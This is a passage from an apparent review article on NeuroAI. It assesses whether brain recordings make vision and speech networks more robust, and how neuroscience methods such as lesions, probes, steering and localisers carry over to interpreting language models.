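Here *x* is the image, *ε* is the size of the change to each pixel, and "sign" keeps only the direction of the change, up or down. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.01, no pixel changes by more than one per cent of the range. But nearly every pixel changes in the direction that increases the network's error, and the effects add up.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. It works, but it takes a lot of computation. Mineault and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most robust networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, needed about as much computation as GPT-3.5 and still performed worse than people. People are robust without any such training. If their robustness comes from the way the visual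 cortex represents images, a network that copied the representation might become robust with less computation.

### Training on recordings from mice

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried this with mice. The animals ran on a treadmill and looked at 5,100 grey photographs, for half a second each, while the researchers recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. Single responses were too noisy to use. The team therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response and used its predictions in place of the recordings. From these they calculated how similar the cortex's responses were for every pair among 5,000 of the images, about 12.5 million pairs. They then trained a classifier both to name pictures and to treat the same pairs as alike:

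*L* = *L*(task) + *α* · (arctanh *S*(network) − arctanh *S*(mouse))²

*S* is the similarity of the responses to two images, between −1 and 1, and *α* sets the strength of the constraint. The arctanh function stretches the scale near its ends, so a mismatch between 0.90 and 0.95 adds more to the penalty than one between 0.10 and 0.15. If the mouse similarity is 0.6 and the network's is 0.2, the penalty is *α*(0.20 − 0.69)², or 0.24*α*.

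The constrained network got about 50 per cent of pictures with heavy random noise right, compared with about 20 per cent for an ordinary network. The gain was smaller against deliberate attacks. The table shows the smallest pixel change that fooled each network on a typical image.

| Training | Smallest successful change |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.0025 |
| Similarities from another vision network | 0.0028 |
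| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.0030 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

The shuffled similarities, which no longer matched the right images, produced more than half of the improvement (0.0005 out of 0.0009), so some of the benefit comes from having any constraint of this form. Networks given adversarial training withstood changes more than eight times as large, according to a figure Li and colleagues took from earlier work. They point out that adversarial training targets exactly this kind of attack and does much worse on others, whereas their network was not trained on any attacks.

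### Smoothing as an explanation

In 2019 it was unclear what the network had learned from the mice. Some of the same researchers later found that it had largely learned to ignore fine detail (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023, *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*). Any image is a sum of coarse patterns, such as the outline of a dog, and fine ones, such as its fur. Attacks on ordinary networks consist mostly of fine patterns. The team combined the coarse part of one image with the fine part of another, and moved the cutoff frequency between coarse and fine until a network was equally likely to name either image. An ordinary network reached that point at 0.53 of the highest frequency the picture could hold. The mouse-trained network reached it at 0.37, so it needed less of the coarse image to recognise it.

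Mice see poorly, which makes this explanation plausible. Neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) respond most strongly to patterns with about 0.04 light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. The photographs were about 67.5 degrees high, so such a pattern would repeat only 2.7 times over the height of an image. The corresponding number for the monkey recordings described below is 16.3.

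The 2023 team also tested the explanation without brain data, by putting a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, they judged the blurred network comparable to networks that engineers had designed to be robust. But too much blur made performance worse, and on larger photographs frequency explained less of the difference between networks.

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) ran a more direct control in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*. They kept the 2019 method but replaced the mouse similarities with similarities between the images' own pixels, which correlate with the mouse values at 0.83. Raw pixel similarity gave some of the benefit. They then set any similarity above 0.8 to 1, any below −0.8 to −1, and everything in between to 0. Networks trained on these simplified targets were as robust as the mouse-trained ones to random noise, to attacks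 designed against a different network, and to an attack that searches by trial and error for the smallest change that fools the network. The two kinds of network also did equally badly against another attack. Because they share this weakness as well as their strengths, they probably work in much the same way.

The mouse recordings were therefore unnecessary for the gain. A defender of NeuroAI could reasonably reply that nobody would have tried this version of pixel similarity without the mouse experiment. Li and colleagues had written in 2019 that, once they understood why the constraint worked, they might be able to use the principle without large-scale recordings. But engineers have blurred images to remove noise for decades, and Attias and colleagues concede that their method falls well short of adversarial training.

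### Monkey data and a built-in visual cortex

In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues put a fixed model of monkey V1 at the front of ordinary classifiers, instead of training on brain recordings. The model applied filters that respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation, with settings based on measurements from monkeys. It then added random noise to imitate the variability of real neurons. Only the later layers learned. According to the summary in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, accuracy under a strong attack rose by 18 percentage points in one network and by 37 in another, the largest gain in this line of work.

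Two generic effects, blurring and noise, could explain part of that. The 2023 paper on low frequencies notes that the filters act much like its own blurring layer. The noise is a more serious concern because it can make a network look more robust than it is. An attacker who calculates the gradient once gets a partly random direction, and with other noisy defences the apparent robustness disappeared when researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Li and colleagues left noisy models out of their 2023 comparison for this reason. Dapello's group tested the components and reported that all of them contributed. But showing that the monkey measurements mattered requires a comparison with a front end that has the same noise and equally smooth filters, with settings that do not come from monkeys.

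In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), Safarani, Nix and colleagues trained one network to classify small grey photographs into 200 categories and to predict the recorded responses of 458 V1 neurons in two monkeys, using the same early layers for both tasks. After training on clean pictures only, the network beat an ordinary one on 9 of 14 kinds of distortion, mostly noise, blur and digital artefacts, but not on weather effects such as fog. Mineault and colleagues put the average gain at 9 per cent.

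As a benchmark, the researchers trained an "oracle" network whose early layers had been trained on distorted pictures, then trained a second network on clean pictures plus predicted neural responses derived from the oracle. The second network was almost as robust as the oracle. Responses to clean pictures can therefore transfer robustness from one system to another, which makes it more plausible that the monkey responses did so too.

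Shuffling the monkey responses removed the benefit, but shuffled responses have no relation to the images, so this control rules out little beyond the effect of adding noise to training. Safarani and colleagues also tested the blur explanation by reconstructing images from the network's activity and comparing them with the originals, filtered to contain the same mix of coarse and fine patterns. The reconstructions had less background noise and stronger edges, so blur does not seem to explain all of the benefit in monkeys. The 2023 analysis also found a much weaker shift towards coarse patterns in the monkey-trained network than in the mouse-trained one. The average change needed to fool the monkey-trained network rose by 37 per cent, compared with 131 per cent for the mouse-trained network. The mouse and monkey studies used different designs and images, but this ranking is what one would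 expect if blur caused most of the improvement.

In 2023, Dapello and colleagues moved to a later visual area, training a network to match the responses of 188 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) to 2,880 images. Accuracy under attack rose by 21 percentage points on images like those the monkeys had seen and by 11 on ordinary photographs. But these attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.001 or 0.002 of the brightness range, less than one step of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Researchers commonly test defences on CIFAR-10 with changes of about 0.03. Dapello's group also found that the improvement did not extend to kinds of object missing from the training set.

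Nearly all these studies compare brain-trained networks with undefended ones, a problem that Mineault and colleagues identify. An engineer who needs a robust classifier would want to know whether brain data adds anything to adversarial training.

### Do robust networks resemble brains?

If resembling a brain makes a network robust, networks made robust in other ways might also resemble brains more closely, and in early vision they do to some extent. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks are tuned to coarser patterns than ordinary ones, in proportions closer to those of monkey V1. Smoothing produces the same property.

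The relation does not hold further along the visual system. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from monkey V4 and IT. It found them no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, even though adversarial training had made them much less similar to ordinary networks. For human vision, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that adversarially robust networks do not necessarily categorize as humans do.

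The brain may also have less robustness to copy than people assume. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests that adversarially trained networks may match the robustness of the corresponding biological representations. If so, copying those biological representations could at best make a network as robust as adversarial training does. Whatever protects a monkey from being fooled would then have to lie in later processing, or in some aspect of the cortex's activity that the comparison misses.

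### Speech, language and human judgements

Since 2025, much of the work has used brain data from people. "Brain-tuning", described in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), trains a finished speech model further to predict fMRI brain scans. The model processes a recording, and an extra layer converts its averaged output into a predicted fMRI response. Training adjusts both that layer and the main body of the model to reduce the squared error. The earliest layers, which extract basic features of the sound, stay fixed. Each participant gets a separate model because the number of usable measurement points differs from person to person.

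*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that the benefits of brain-tuning include a more efficient match to brain data. *RABBiT* (2026) uses brain-tuning to predict a person's brain responses to speech with few or no recordings from that person. These results are useful to neuroscientists, but we would expect training on brain data to make a model better at predicting it. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) is more informative because it tests the model on a different kind of recording. The fMRI signal is slow, whereas ECoG electrodes on the surface of the brain pick up electrical activity within milliseconds. A model that had learned only the quirks of the fMRI scanner should not get better at predicting ECoG recordings, so the improvement suggests that the model learned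 more than those quirks.

Brain-tuning is useful for AI if it makes a speech model better at something people want from it. An earlier brain-tuning study reported better understanding of meaning, but that improvement may not have required brain data. Brain scans of people listening to stories partly reflect what the words mean, which speech models trained on sound tend to represent poorly. A transcript supplies the same information and costs almost nothing. A control experiment would give a second copy of the model the same amount of extra training on text, or on a language model's activations, and compare the two copies.

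Vision models have gained little from brain data recently. In the November 2026 scaling study discussed earlier, training on brain data barely raised a vision transformer's brain score. Human judgements look more promising. In a 2025 Nature paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, used it to label a much larger set of images, and trained other vision models on those labels. The resulting models agreed better with people, learned new categories from fewer examples, and coped better with unfamiliar images. This supports the idea of learning from humans, but the method needed no brain recordings. Behavioural data is far cheaper to collect, so an engineer would need evidence that brain data adds something to it before paying for brain recordings.

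### How much robustness transfers, and how much data it takes

Mineault and colleagues studied the transfer problem in a simulation where, unlike in a laboratory, they could generate as much data as they liked. They trained a small network adversarially to recognise artificial digits, each a list of 40 numbers. This robust network, the teacher, stood in for the brain. They then trained students of the same design to give the teacher's answers and, in some runs, to match its internal similarities as well:

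*L* = (1 − *β*) · *L*(answers) + *β* · *L*(representations)

A larger *β* puts more weight on the representations. The paper gives a range of 0 to 300 for *β*, but that cannot apply to the formula as printed, because any value above 1 would reward wrong answers. Every student saw 1.28 million examples in total. The number of different examples ranged from 5,000, each seen 256 times, to 640,000, each seen twice.

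Matching representations helped at every size. With 5,000 examples and a fairly strong attack, students that learned only the answers scored 45 per cent, those that also matched the teacher's representations scored 62 per cent, and adversarially trained students scored 68 per cent. Matching the teacher's representations of clean examples therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between learning only the answers and adversarial training. Combining matching with adversarial training added at most one percentage point over adversarial training alone. Mineault and colleagues estimate that roughly doubling the computation would produce the same gain.

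The simulation is close to a best case. The student had the same design as the teacher and complete, noiseless access to its activity, whereas electrodes sample a tiny fraction of a brain. When the team repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and added noise at 5 or 10 per cent of the size of the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Single-trial brain recordings are usually far noisier.

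Researchers can reduce noise by averaging over repeated presentations, but it falls only with the square root of the number of repeats. If the noise in one trial is as large as the signal, reducing it to 5 per cent of the signal takes 400 repeats of every image. The mouse study instead trained a predictive model, or digital twin, and used its noiseless output. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate that a twin could explain 80 per cent of the predictable variation in a neuron's responses to natural images after about 3 hours of recording in monkey V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in monkey V4.

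Those times are feasible, but 80 per cent may not be good enough. The unexplained 20 per cent corresponds to an error about 45 per cent as large as the variation in the signal (the square root of 0.2). This figure is not strictly comparable with the noise in the simulation, because a twin's errors are systematic and the noise was random, but the difference is large. The mouse study gained from imperfect predictions, which may be another sign that it transferred a coarse property such as smoothness. Nobody has estimated how much recording it would take to transfer anything finer. Mineault and colleagues think one of the main bottlenecks is the lack of recordings from animals looking at adversarial images.

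Recording technology is improving, though mostly more slowly than AI. The same team used papers published since 1990 to estimate how quickly the number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown. The last column extends each trend by ten years.

| Capacity | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 4-fold |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
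| Computation used for AI | 6 to 10 months | 4,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold |

The number of neurons that imaging can record is growing faster, but imaging detects calcium entering the cells instead of the spikes themselves, and its signal quality varies a great deal. If larger AI models need more brain data, neuroscience cannot collect it fast enough. A general principle would avoid this problem, because engineers could use it without more recordings. The pixel-similarity method is a modest example of such a principle.

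### The embodied Turing test

NeuroAI researchers hope to borrow more than vision from the brain. In 2023, Zador and his co-authors proposed the embodied Turing test, which a whole artificial animal passes if it behaves indistinguishably from a living one. They suggested that an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through the trees.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* explains the standard with an analogy to weather and climate. Nobody can predict exactly where a beaver will put its next stick, just as nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. A virtual beaver should instead match the equivalent of climate, which is how real beavers behave across many situations, including ones it was not trained on. Human observers would judge the match at first. Mineault and colleagues suggest that programs trained on those judgements could later replace the observers,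 with precautions against virtual animals that learn to satisfy the program without behaving like real ones.

The test does not depend on how engineers built the artificial animal. Engineers who knew no neuroscience could pass it with enough video of beavers and enough computation. Passing would show that a machine had reached the goal the NeuroAI researchers set. To credit neuroscience, researchers would have to compare that machine with one that had the same body and training but no design borrowed from neuroscience.

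### The virtual rodent

The best-known virtual mammal is a rat described by Diego Aldarondo and colleagues in Nature in 2024. They tracked the movements of real rats in three dimensions and trained a network by reinforcement learning to make a simulated rat body reproduce them. The body has mass and joints and obeys simulated physics, so the network had to learn what forces to apply. They also recorded neurons in two movement areas of the real rats' brains. The network's activity predicted the activity of those neurons better than any measurement of the rats' movements did.

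The virtual rodent is evidence that artificial networks help to explain brains, but it does not test whether brain data improves AI, because its training used no brain recordings. It also suggests that the body matters to explaining the brain. Zador and colleagues make a similar point about flies, whose visual system is tuned to the visual motion that their own flight produces. A good control would be to train the same network to move a body with the wrong proportions. If it predicted the rat's neurons equally well, that would suggest the realistic body contributed little to the original prediction.

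The virtual rodent is far from passing the embodied Turing test. It follows movements that a real rat has already made and has no goals of its own. It might fool a judge who watched a short clip, but not one who put it in an unfamiliar room with food and another rat. Rats also rely heavily on whisker touch and smell, which Mineault and colleagues list among the hardest senses to simulate.

### Networks built from the fly's connectome

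Researchers can build a network from the fruit fly's wiring. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this in 2024 for the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. The connectome determined which of 64 cell types connected to which, and with how many synapses. It did not include the properties of the cells or the strength of a synapse, so the team found those 734 unknown numbers by training the network to detect motion in video. Although they did not train it on recordings of neural activity, the network agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including findings about which cells respond to movement in a particular direction.

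This is an impressive result about flies, but it doesn't establish whether the wiring is useful to engineers. Researchers could test that by training an ordinary network with the same number of adjustable values on the same videos and comparing the two networks. To show that the precise wiring matters for predicting the activity of the fly's cells, they could scramble the connections, keep their number the same, and train the network again.

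In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the fly's central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and no training. Every neuron followed the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passed a threshold. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to determine whether it excited or inhibited others. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. This shows that the wiring carries a good deal of information about simple reflexes. But the model does not include hunger or learning, which both affect how a real fly responds to sugar.

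In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a version of this model to a simulated body and released a video of the virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. The brain map leaves out the nerve cord, where about 15,000 more neurons help coordinate the legs, so the company used the brain model's output to steer ready-made movement controllers. That makes it hard to tell from the video how much the connectome contributed. The company could test this by replacing the brain model with a scrambled version, or with a few lines of code that start the same routines when the fly meets food or dust. If viewers noticed no difference, the lifelike movement would be coming from the controllers.

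## Neuroscience methods applied to artificial networks

Eon Systems could test how much its virtual fly's behavior depends on the connectome by damaging the brain model and checking whether the fly still walks. Neurologists have reasoned this way since 1861, when Paul Broca described a patient who had lost the ability to speak after damage to the left frontal lobe. Most interpretability methods have a counterpart in brain research, although some developed independently.

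| Question | Brains | Artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| What does one cell or unit respond to? | Tuning curve | Tuning curve |
| What information is present? | Pattern analysis of brain scans | Probe |
| What fails without this part? | Lesion | Ablation, activation patching |
| What changes if this part is more active? | Stimulation | Steering |
| Which parts serve this function? | Localiser task | The same task, given to a model |
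| What components make up a mixed signal? | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder |

### Tuning curves and preferred stimuli

To plot a tuning curve, a neuroscientist varies one property of a stimulus and records how strongly a neuron responds. A cell in the visual cortex might fire 40 times a second for a vertical bar, 15 times for a bar tilted by 20 degrees, and hardly at all for a horizontal one. The stimulus at the curve's peak is called the neuron's preferred stimulus.

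In 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and collaborators studied units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves. Each unit responds most to a curve facing one way, and its response falls as the curve rotates. The researchers then examined the weights leading into these units. Earlier units that detect short lines excite a curve detector if the lines lie along the curve it detects, and inhibit it if they point the wrong way. To check this account, the team set the weights of a small network by hand and got units that responded to curves much as the trained ones did. A wrong reading of the weights would probably not have produced working detectors. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest part of a network's graph that is responsible for a task, and the curve detectors with their inputs are a standard example.

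Tuning curves can also mislead, depending on how researchers choose the units. Some neurons in monkeys fire most for a particular number of items, such as four dots, and less for three or five. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) looked for similar units in 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Every model had units strongly tuned to number, and the best unit in each reached a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 on examples not used to select it.

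But when they ranked units by how well a straight line fit the response, they found only units whose activity rose or fell steadily with the number. That method cannot find the peaked tuning seen in the monkey. A unit that peaks at 5 on a scale from 1 to 9, and falls off equally on both sides, has a correlation of zero with the number. When they ranked units by how well a curve with a bend fit the response, they found peaked units in every model. These were common among the 30 best-tuned units in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but rare or absent among those in the Qwen models. In the first three families, the peaked units also kept much of their tuning when numbers were written as words ("seventeen" instead of "17"). Their tuning curves for digits and words correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random units, so these units respond partly to the number and partly to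 how it is written.

A related mistake is to choose units and measure them on the same data. Some neurons in the human brain respond to one particular person or landmark, and Wu and colleagues searched a language model for units that were equally selective. The gap between the response to the target concept and to everything else was about 6 standard deviations on the examples used for the search, but only about 2 on new examples. For several concepts, the gap on new examples was smaller than the gap for made-up concepts. Brain-imaging researchers call this mistake "double dipping" and have argued about it since 2009.

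### Pattern analysis and probes

Early brain-imaging studies looked for areas that became more active during a task. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues looked instead at the pattern of activity across the temporal cortex while people viewed faces, houses, shoes and other objects. They could tell from the pattern which category a person was looking at, even after leaving out the areas that responded most strongly to that category. The information was spread over many areas, each carrying only a little of it.

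A probe does the same with a network's activations. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, with weights fitted to predict something the researcher already knows, such as whether a word is a noun. Barez and colleagues date the peak of this work to 2016 to 2019, when researchers compiled long lists of properties they could read out of language models, from sentence length to grammatical roles.

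Like an encoding model, a probe can fit noise if it has more activations than examples. Testing on new examples solves that problem, but the same words tend to appear in the training and test sets, so a probe can still succeed by memorising each word's label. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in which each word gets a random label, the same in training and testing, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict it. If a probe gets 95 per cent right on parts of speech and 90 per cent on the random labels, most of its success could come from memorisation.

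Wu and colleagues used linear probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations when the prompt named that city. The probes worked in every model they tested, so the coordinates can be extracted with a weighted sum of activations. This does not show that the models use the coordinates to answer questions about travel.

### Lesions, ablation and patching

The simplest intervention is zero-ablation, which sets a unit's activation to zero. Like a lesion, it can do damage unrelated to the unit's function. Units are seldom at zero in normal use, so the later layers receive activity that never occurred in training, which may explain any drop in performance. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is less disruptive, though the resulting activity can still be unusual.

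Activation patching avoids most of this problem by using an activation from another real input. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) illustrates the method with the phrases "The keys on the cabinet", which takes "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which takes "is". A researcher runs the model on both phrases, then runs it on the first again, replacing one unit's activation with its activation from the second. If this makes the model more likely to predict "is", the unit carries information about whether the subject is plural, and the model uses that information.

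Testing every unit this way takes one run per unit. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, with the same calculus that trains the network:

effect ≈ (*z*′ − *z*) · ∂*m*/∂*z*

*z* is the unit's activation on the original phrase, *z*′ is its activation on the altered one, and *m* measures how strongly the model favours the right verb. If replacing *z* with *z*′ would lower the activation from 2 to 0.5, and *m* rises by 0.4 for each increase of 1 in the activation, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. The method needs only two runs forward through the network and one backward, but it is approximate, so researchers usually check the most important units directly. Neuroscience has no equivalent, because nobody can calculate how an animal's behaviour would change with the activity of each of its neurons.

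Researchers learn more from lesions if they also record how behaviour fails. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, borrowed a test for aphasia, the loss of language that follows some brain injuries. They made 2,528 lesions in five models of about a billion parameters each, by setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one component to zero. Another language model scored the damaged models' writing for symptoms. For comparison, it scored 5,000 texts from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without.

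Every symptom Roll and colleagues tested for appeared, but mostly not in the proportions found in patients. Damage to attention produced symptoms in 57 per cent of responses, and damage to the feed-forward layers (which process each word's activations separately) produced them in 59 per cent. Feed-forward damage led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage did more to disrupt fluency and the forms of words. Roll and colleagues conclude from these model results that human aphasias depend on how the human brain happens to organise language, and do not follow from the structure of language itself.

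They also found that lesioning any single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters caused no detectable symptoms. Neighbouring layers apparently compensate, so the absence of a symptom does not show that a component does nothing. A second study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), used a clinical classification of aphasia to guide its lesions and found that different kinds of impairment were heavily entangled.

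### Stimulation and steering

In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome passed a weak current through small groups of motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys that were judging which way a field of dots was moving. The monkeys' answers shifted towards the direction those neurons preferred. Steering is the artificial version. To steer a model towards Paris, a researcher averages its activations over sentences about Paris, subtracts the average for neutral sentences, and adds the resulting direction *d* to the activations *h* while the model writes about something else:

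*h*′ = *h* + *c* · ‖*h*‖ · *d*/‖*d*‖

The bars denote the length of an activation vector, so *c* is the size of the push as a fraction of the activity already there. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a neutral story shifted towards the topic of the Eiffel Tower and stayed fluent.

Researchers commonly leave out the two lengths and add a fixed multiple of *d*. Wu and colleagues found that the same multiple then changes activity by a different proportion in each model, from 12 to 27 per cent of the existing activity across five Qwen3 models. Measured that way, steering seemed to work better as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they corrected the units, compared Paris words with Tokyo words instead of counting Paris words alone, and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer clear. The effect rose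 by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase remains possible.

Pushing harder did not always help either. The effect grew with *c* up to a point and then shrank as the text fell apart.

### Localising language in a model

Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists find them in each person with a localiser task. The participant reads sentences and lists of made-up words in a scanner, and the researchers mark the places that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same material, 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They ranked the units at the output of every layer by how much more active each unit was for sentences than for non-words. A model with 32 layers of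 4,096 units has 131,072 units, so the top 1 per cent is about 1,300.

They then set the selected units to zero and tested the model's grammar and language understanding. The table gives LLaMA-2-7B's scores on three standard tests. On BLiMP, where the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, guessing scores 50.

| Units removed | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
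| None | 81.1 | 85.6 | 50.6 | 72.4 |
| 0.125% most selective for language | 46.1 | 66.9 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| 1% most selective for language | 26.8 | 56.0 | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| 1% at random | 80.6 | 84.5 | 47.4 | 70.9 |

In this model, removing about 160 selective units did far more harm than removing 1,300 random ones. The gap was smaller in some of the other models, but in all ten, removing the most selective 1 per cent of units did more harm than removing a random 1 per cent. The selected units also responded less to scrambled sentences than to normal ones, as language areas in the brain do. They predicted brain recordings better than random units, but this advantage disappeared when each group contained 0.5 per cent or more of the model's units.

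Hanna and colleagues doubt that these units form a language network. In many language models, a few units have activations up to 20 times larger than their neighbours', and storing those values less precisely can ruin the model. A method that selects units by large differences in activation will tend to pick these high-activation units, while a random sample will usually miss them. AlKhamissi's own tables may include a random sample that caught some. In Gemma-2B, removing 0.5 per cent of units at random lowered the average score by less than one point, but removing 1 per cent lowered it by more than nine.

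The experiment also lacks half the evidence available for brains. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not test for this in their models, because a model without its language units cannot understand any question. They also applied localisers for demanding reasoning and for theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe), but found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models and for theory of mind in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with 16 models and better controls, and found weaker evidence of specialisation. On a mathematics test, removing the least active units did more damage than removing the most active ones. Units from the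 arithmetic localiser mattered more for theory of mind than units from the theory-of-mind localiser did.

Methods that select units by their effects have done better. Hanna and colleagues used patching to find the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for different grammar and vocabulary tasks shared few connections, with a median overlap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their overlap with circuits for recalling facts or following a story was only slightly lower, at 0.11. However, the grammar and vocabulary circuits performed one another's tasks better than they performed the fact and story tasks, which is weak evidence that they have something in common.

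In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they replaced the activity of the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the largest estimated effect and measured the loss of accuracy on the other 45 tasks.

| Source of the removed neurons | Loss on tasks of the same kind | Loss on other tasks |
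|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models without their language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as well as before, a separation AlKhamissi's team couldn't test for. Setting the neurons to zero gave similar results, so the improvement seems to come more from how Han and colleagues selected neurons than from how they removed them. Shared vocabulary does not fully explain the grouping, because GPT-2, which handles words well enough but failed the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else.

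The neurons this method finds are narrower in function than "a language network", though. Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as "key" and "keys", so the method finds the neurons that respond to that detail. It would miss much of what a model does to understand a sentence, because that processing is the same for both versions.

One theory is that brains specialise to save energy, since separate groups of neurons allow most cells to stay silent. Han and colleagues conclude that saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation, because language models specialised even though nothing in their training penalises activity. This inference is reasonable, but the models learned from text written by people, whose brains already had this organisation.

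### From single neurons to populations

Wu and colleagues could steer the models they studied using a direction across many units, but clamping the single unit most selective for a concept only made the models' writing worse. Neuroscientists had come to a similar view of the cortex over several decades. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos found that neurons in a monkey's motor cortex are each broadly tuned to the direction of an arm movement. No single cell specifies the movement, but adding up the cells' preferred directions, weighted by how strongly each cell is firing, predicts it well.

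The study of single neurons faced a bigger challenge in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and following rules. Many cells there have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to a combination of picture, rule and moment in the task, and have no simple description. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued that mixed selectivity is useful. Suppose a monkey should press a lever for a cat and not for a dog, but a signal sometimes reverses the rule. Let *a* be 1 for a cat and *b* be 1 if the rule is reversed, and let both be 0 otherwise. The monkey should press if exactly one of them is 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of *a* and *b* can separate those two cases from the other two. But if a third neuron fires only for a cat under the reversed rule, its activity is *ab*, and the sum *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is 1 only when the monkey should press. Mixed cells thus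 let later neurons read out many different rules with a weighted sum. In the recordings, the variety of such combinations fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

Polysemantic units also led interpretability researchers away from single neurons, but these researchers usually explain such units by superposition. The superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2022, holds that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Rigotti's neurons combine variables to make new information easy to read, whereas superposition packs unrelated features together to save space, which causes some interference. Either can make a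 single unit look meaningless, which is a reason to study the geometry of the whole population. *Towards a Unified Interpretability of Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* describes the two fields as moving in parallel from single neurons to abstract features and then to the shape of representations.

### Why the analysis of dynamics has transferred less well

Neuroscientists also study how the activity of a population moves over time. The method suits any system that updates its state by the same rule at every step:

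*h*(*t*+1) = *F*(*h*(*t*), *x*(*t*))

Here *h* is the state and *x* is the input. Researchers look for fixed points, where *F* leaves the state unchanged. A set of fixed points can hold a memory, and the paths between them can describe a decision. Recurrent networks work this way, and as early as 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced how the state of a small one changed as it processed a sentence.

A transformer has no such state. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that it takes in the whole text in a single pass. Each layer usually has its own weights, so there is no single *F* to analyse, and the pass ends after a fixed number of layers whether or not the activity has settled. When the model writes, each new word becomes part of the next input, which creates a loop. But each step of that loop involves choosing one word from a list, and the text grows each time,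 so the standard mathematics of smooth, fixed-size systems does not apply easily.

### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

If features overlap in a population, researchers need a way to separate them. Most have used a method that comes from theories of vision. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory systems recode their input to remove redundancy. In 1972 he proposed that a perception corresponds to activity in a few cells, each with a specific meaning, while a very large number of other cells stay silent.

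In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned the idea into an algorithm. They took small patches of nature photographs and searched for a set of basic patterns, only a few of which would be needed to rebuild any patch. The patterns that emerged were short stripes and edges at particular places and angles, much like the preferred stimuli of the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had described, even though the algorithm had used no brain data. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders directly to this work.

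Applied to a network, the method approximates a list of activations *h* as

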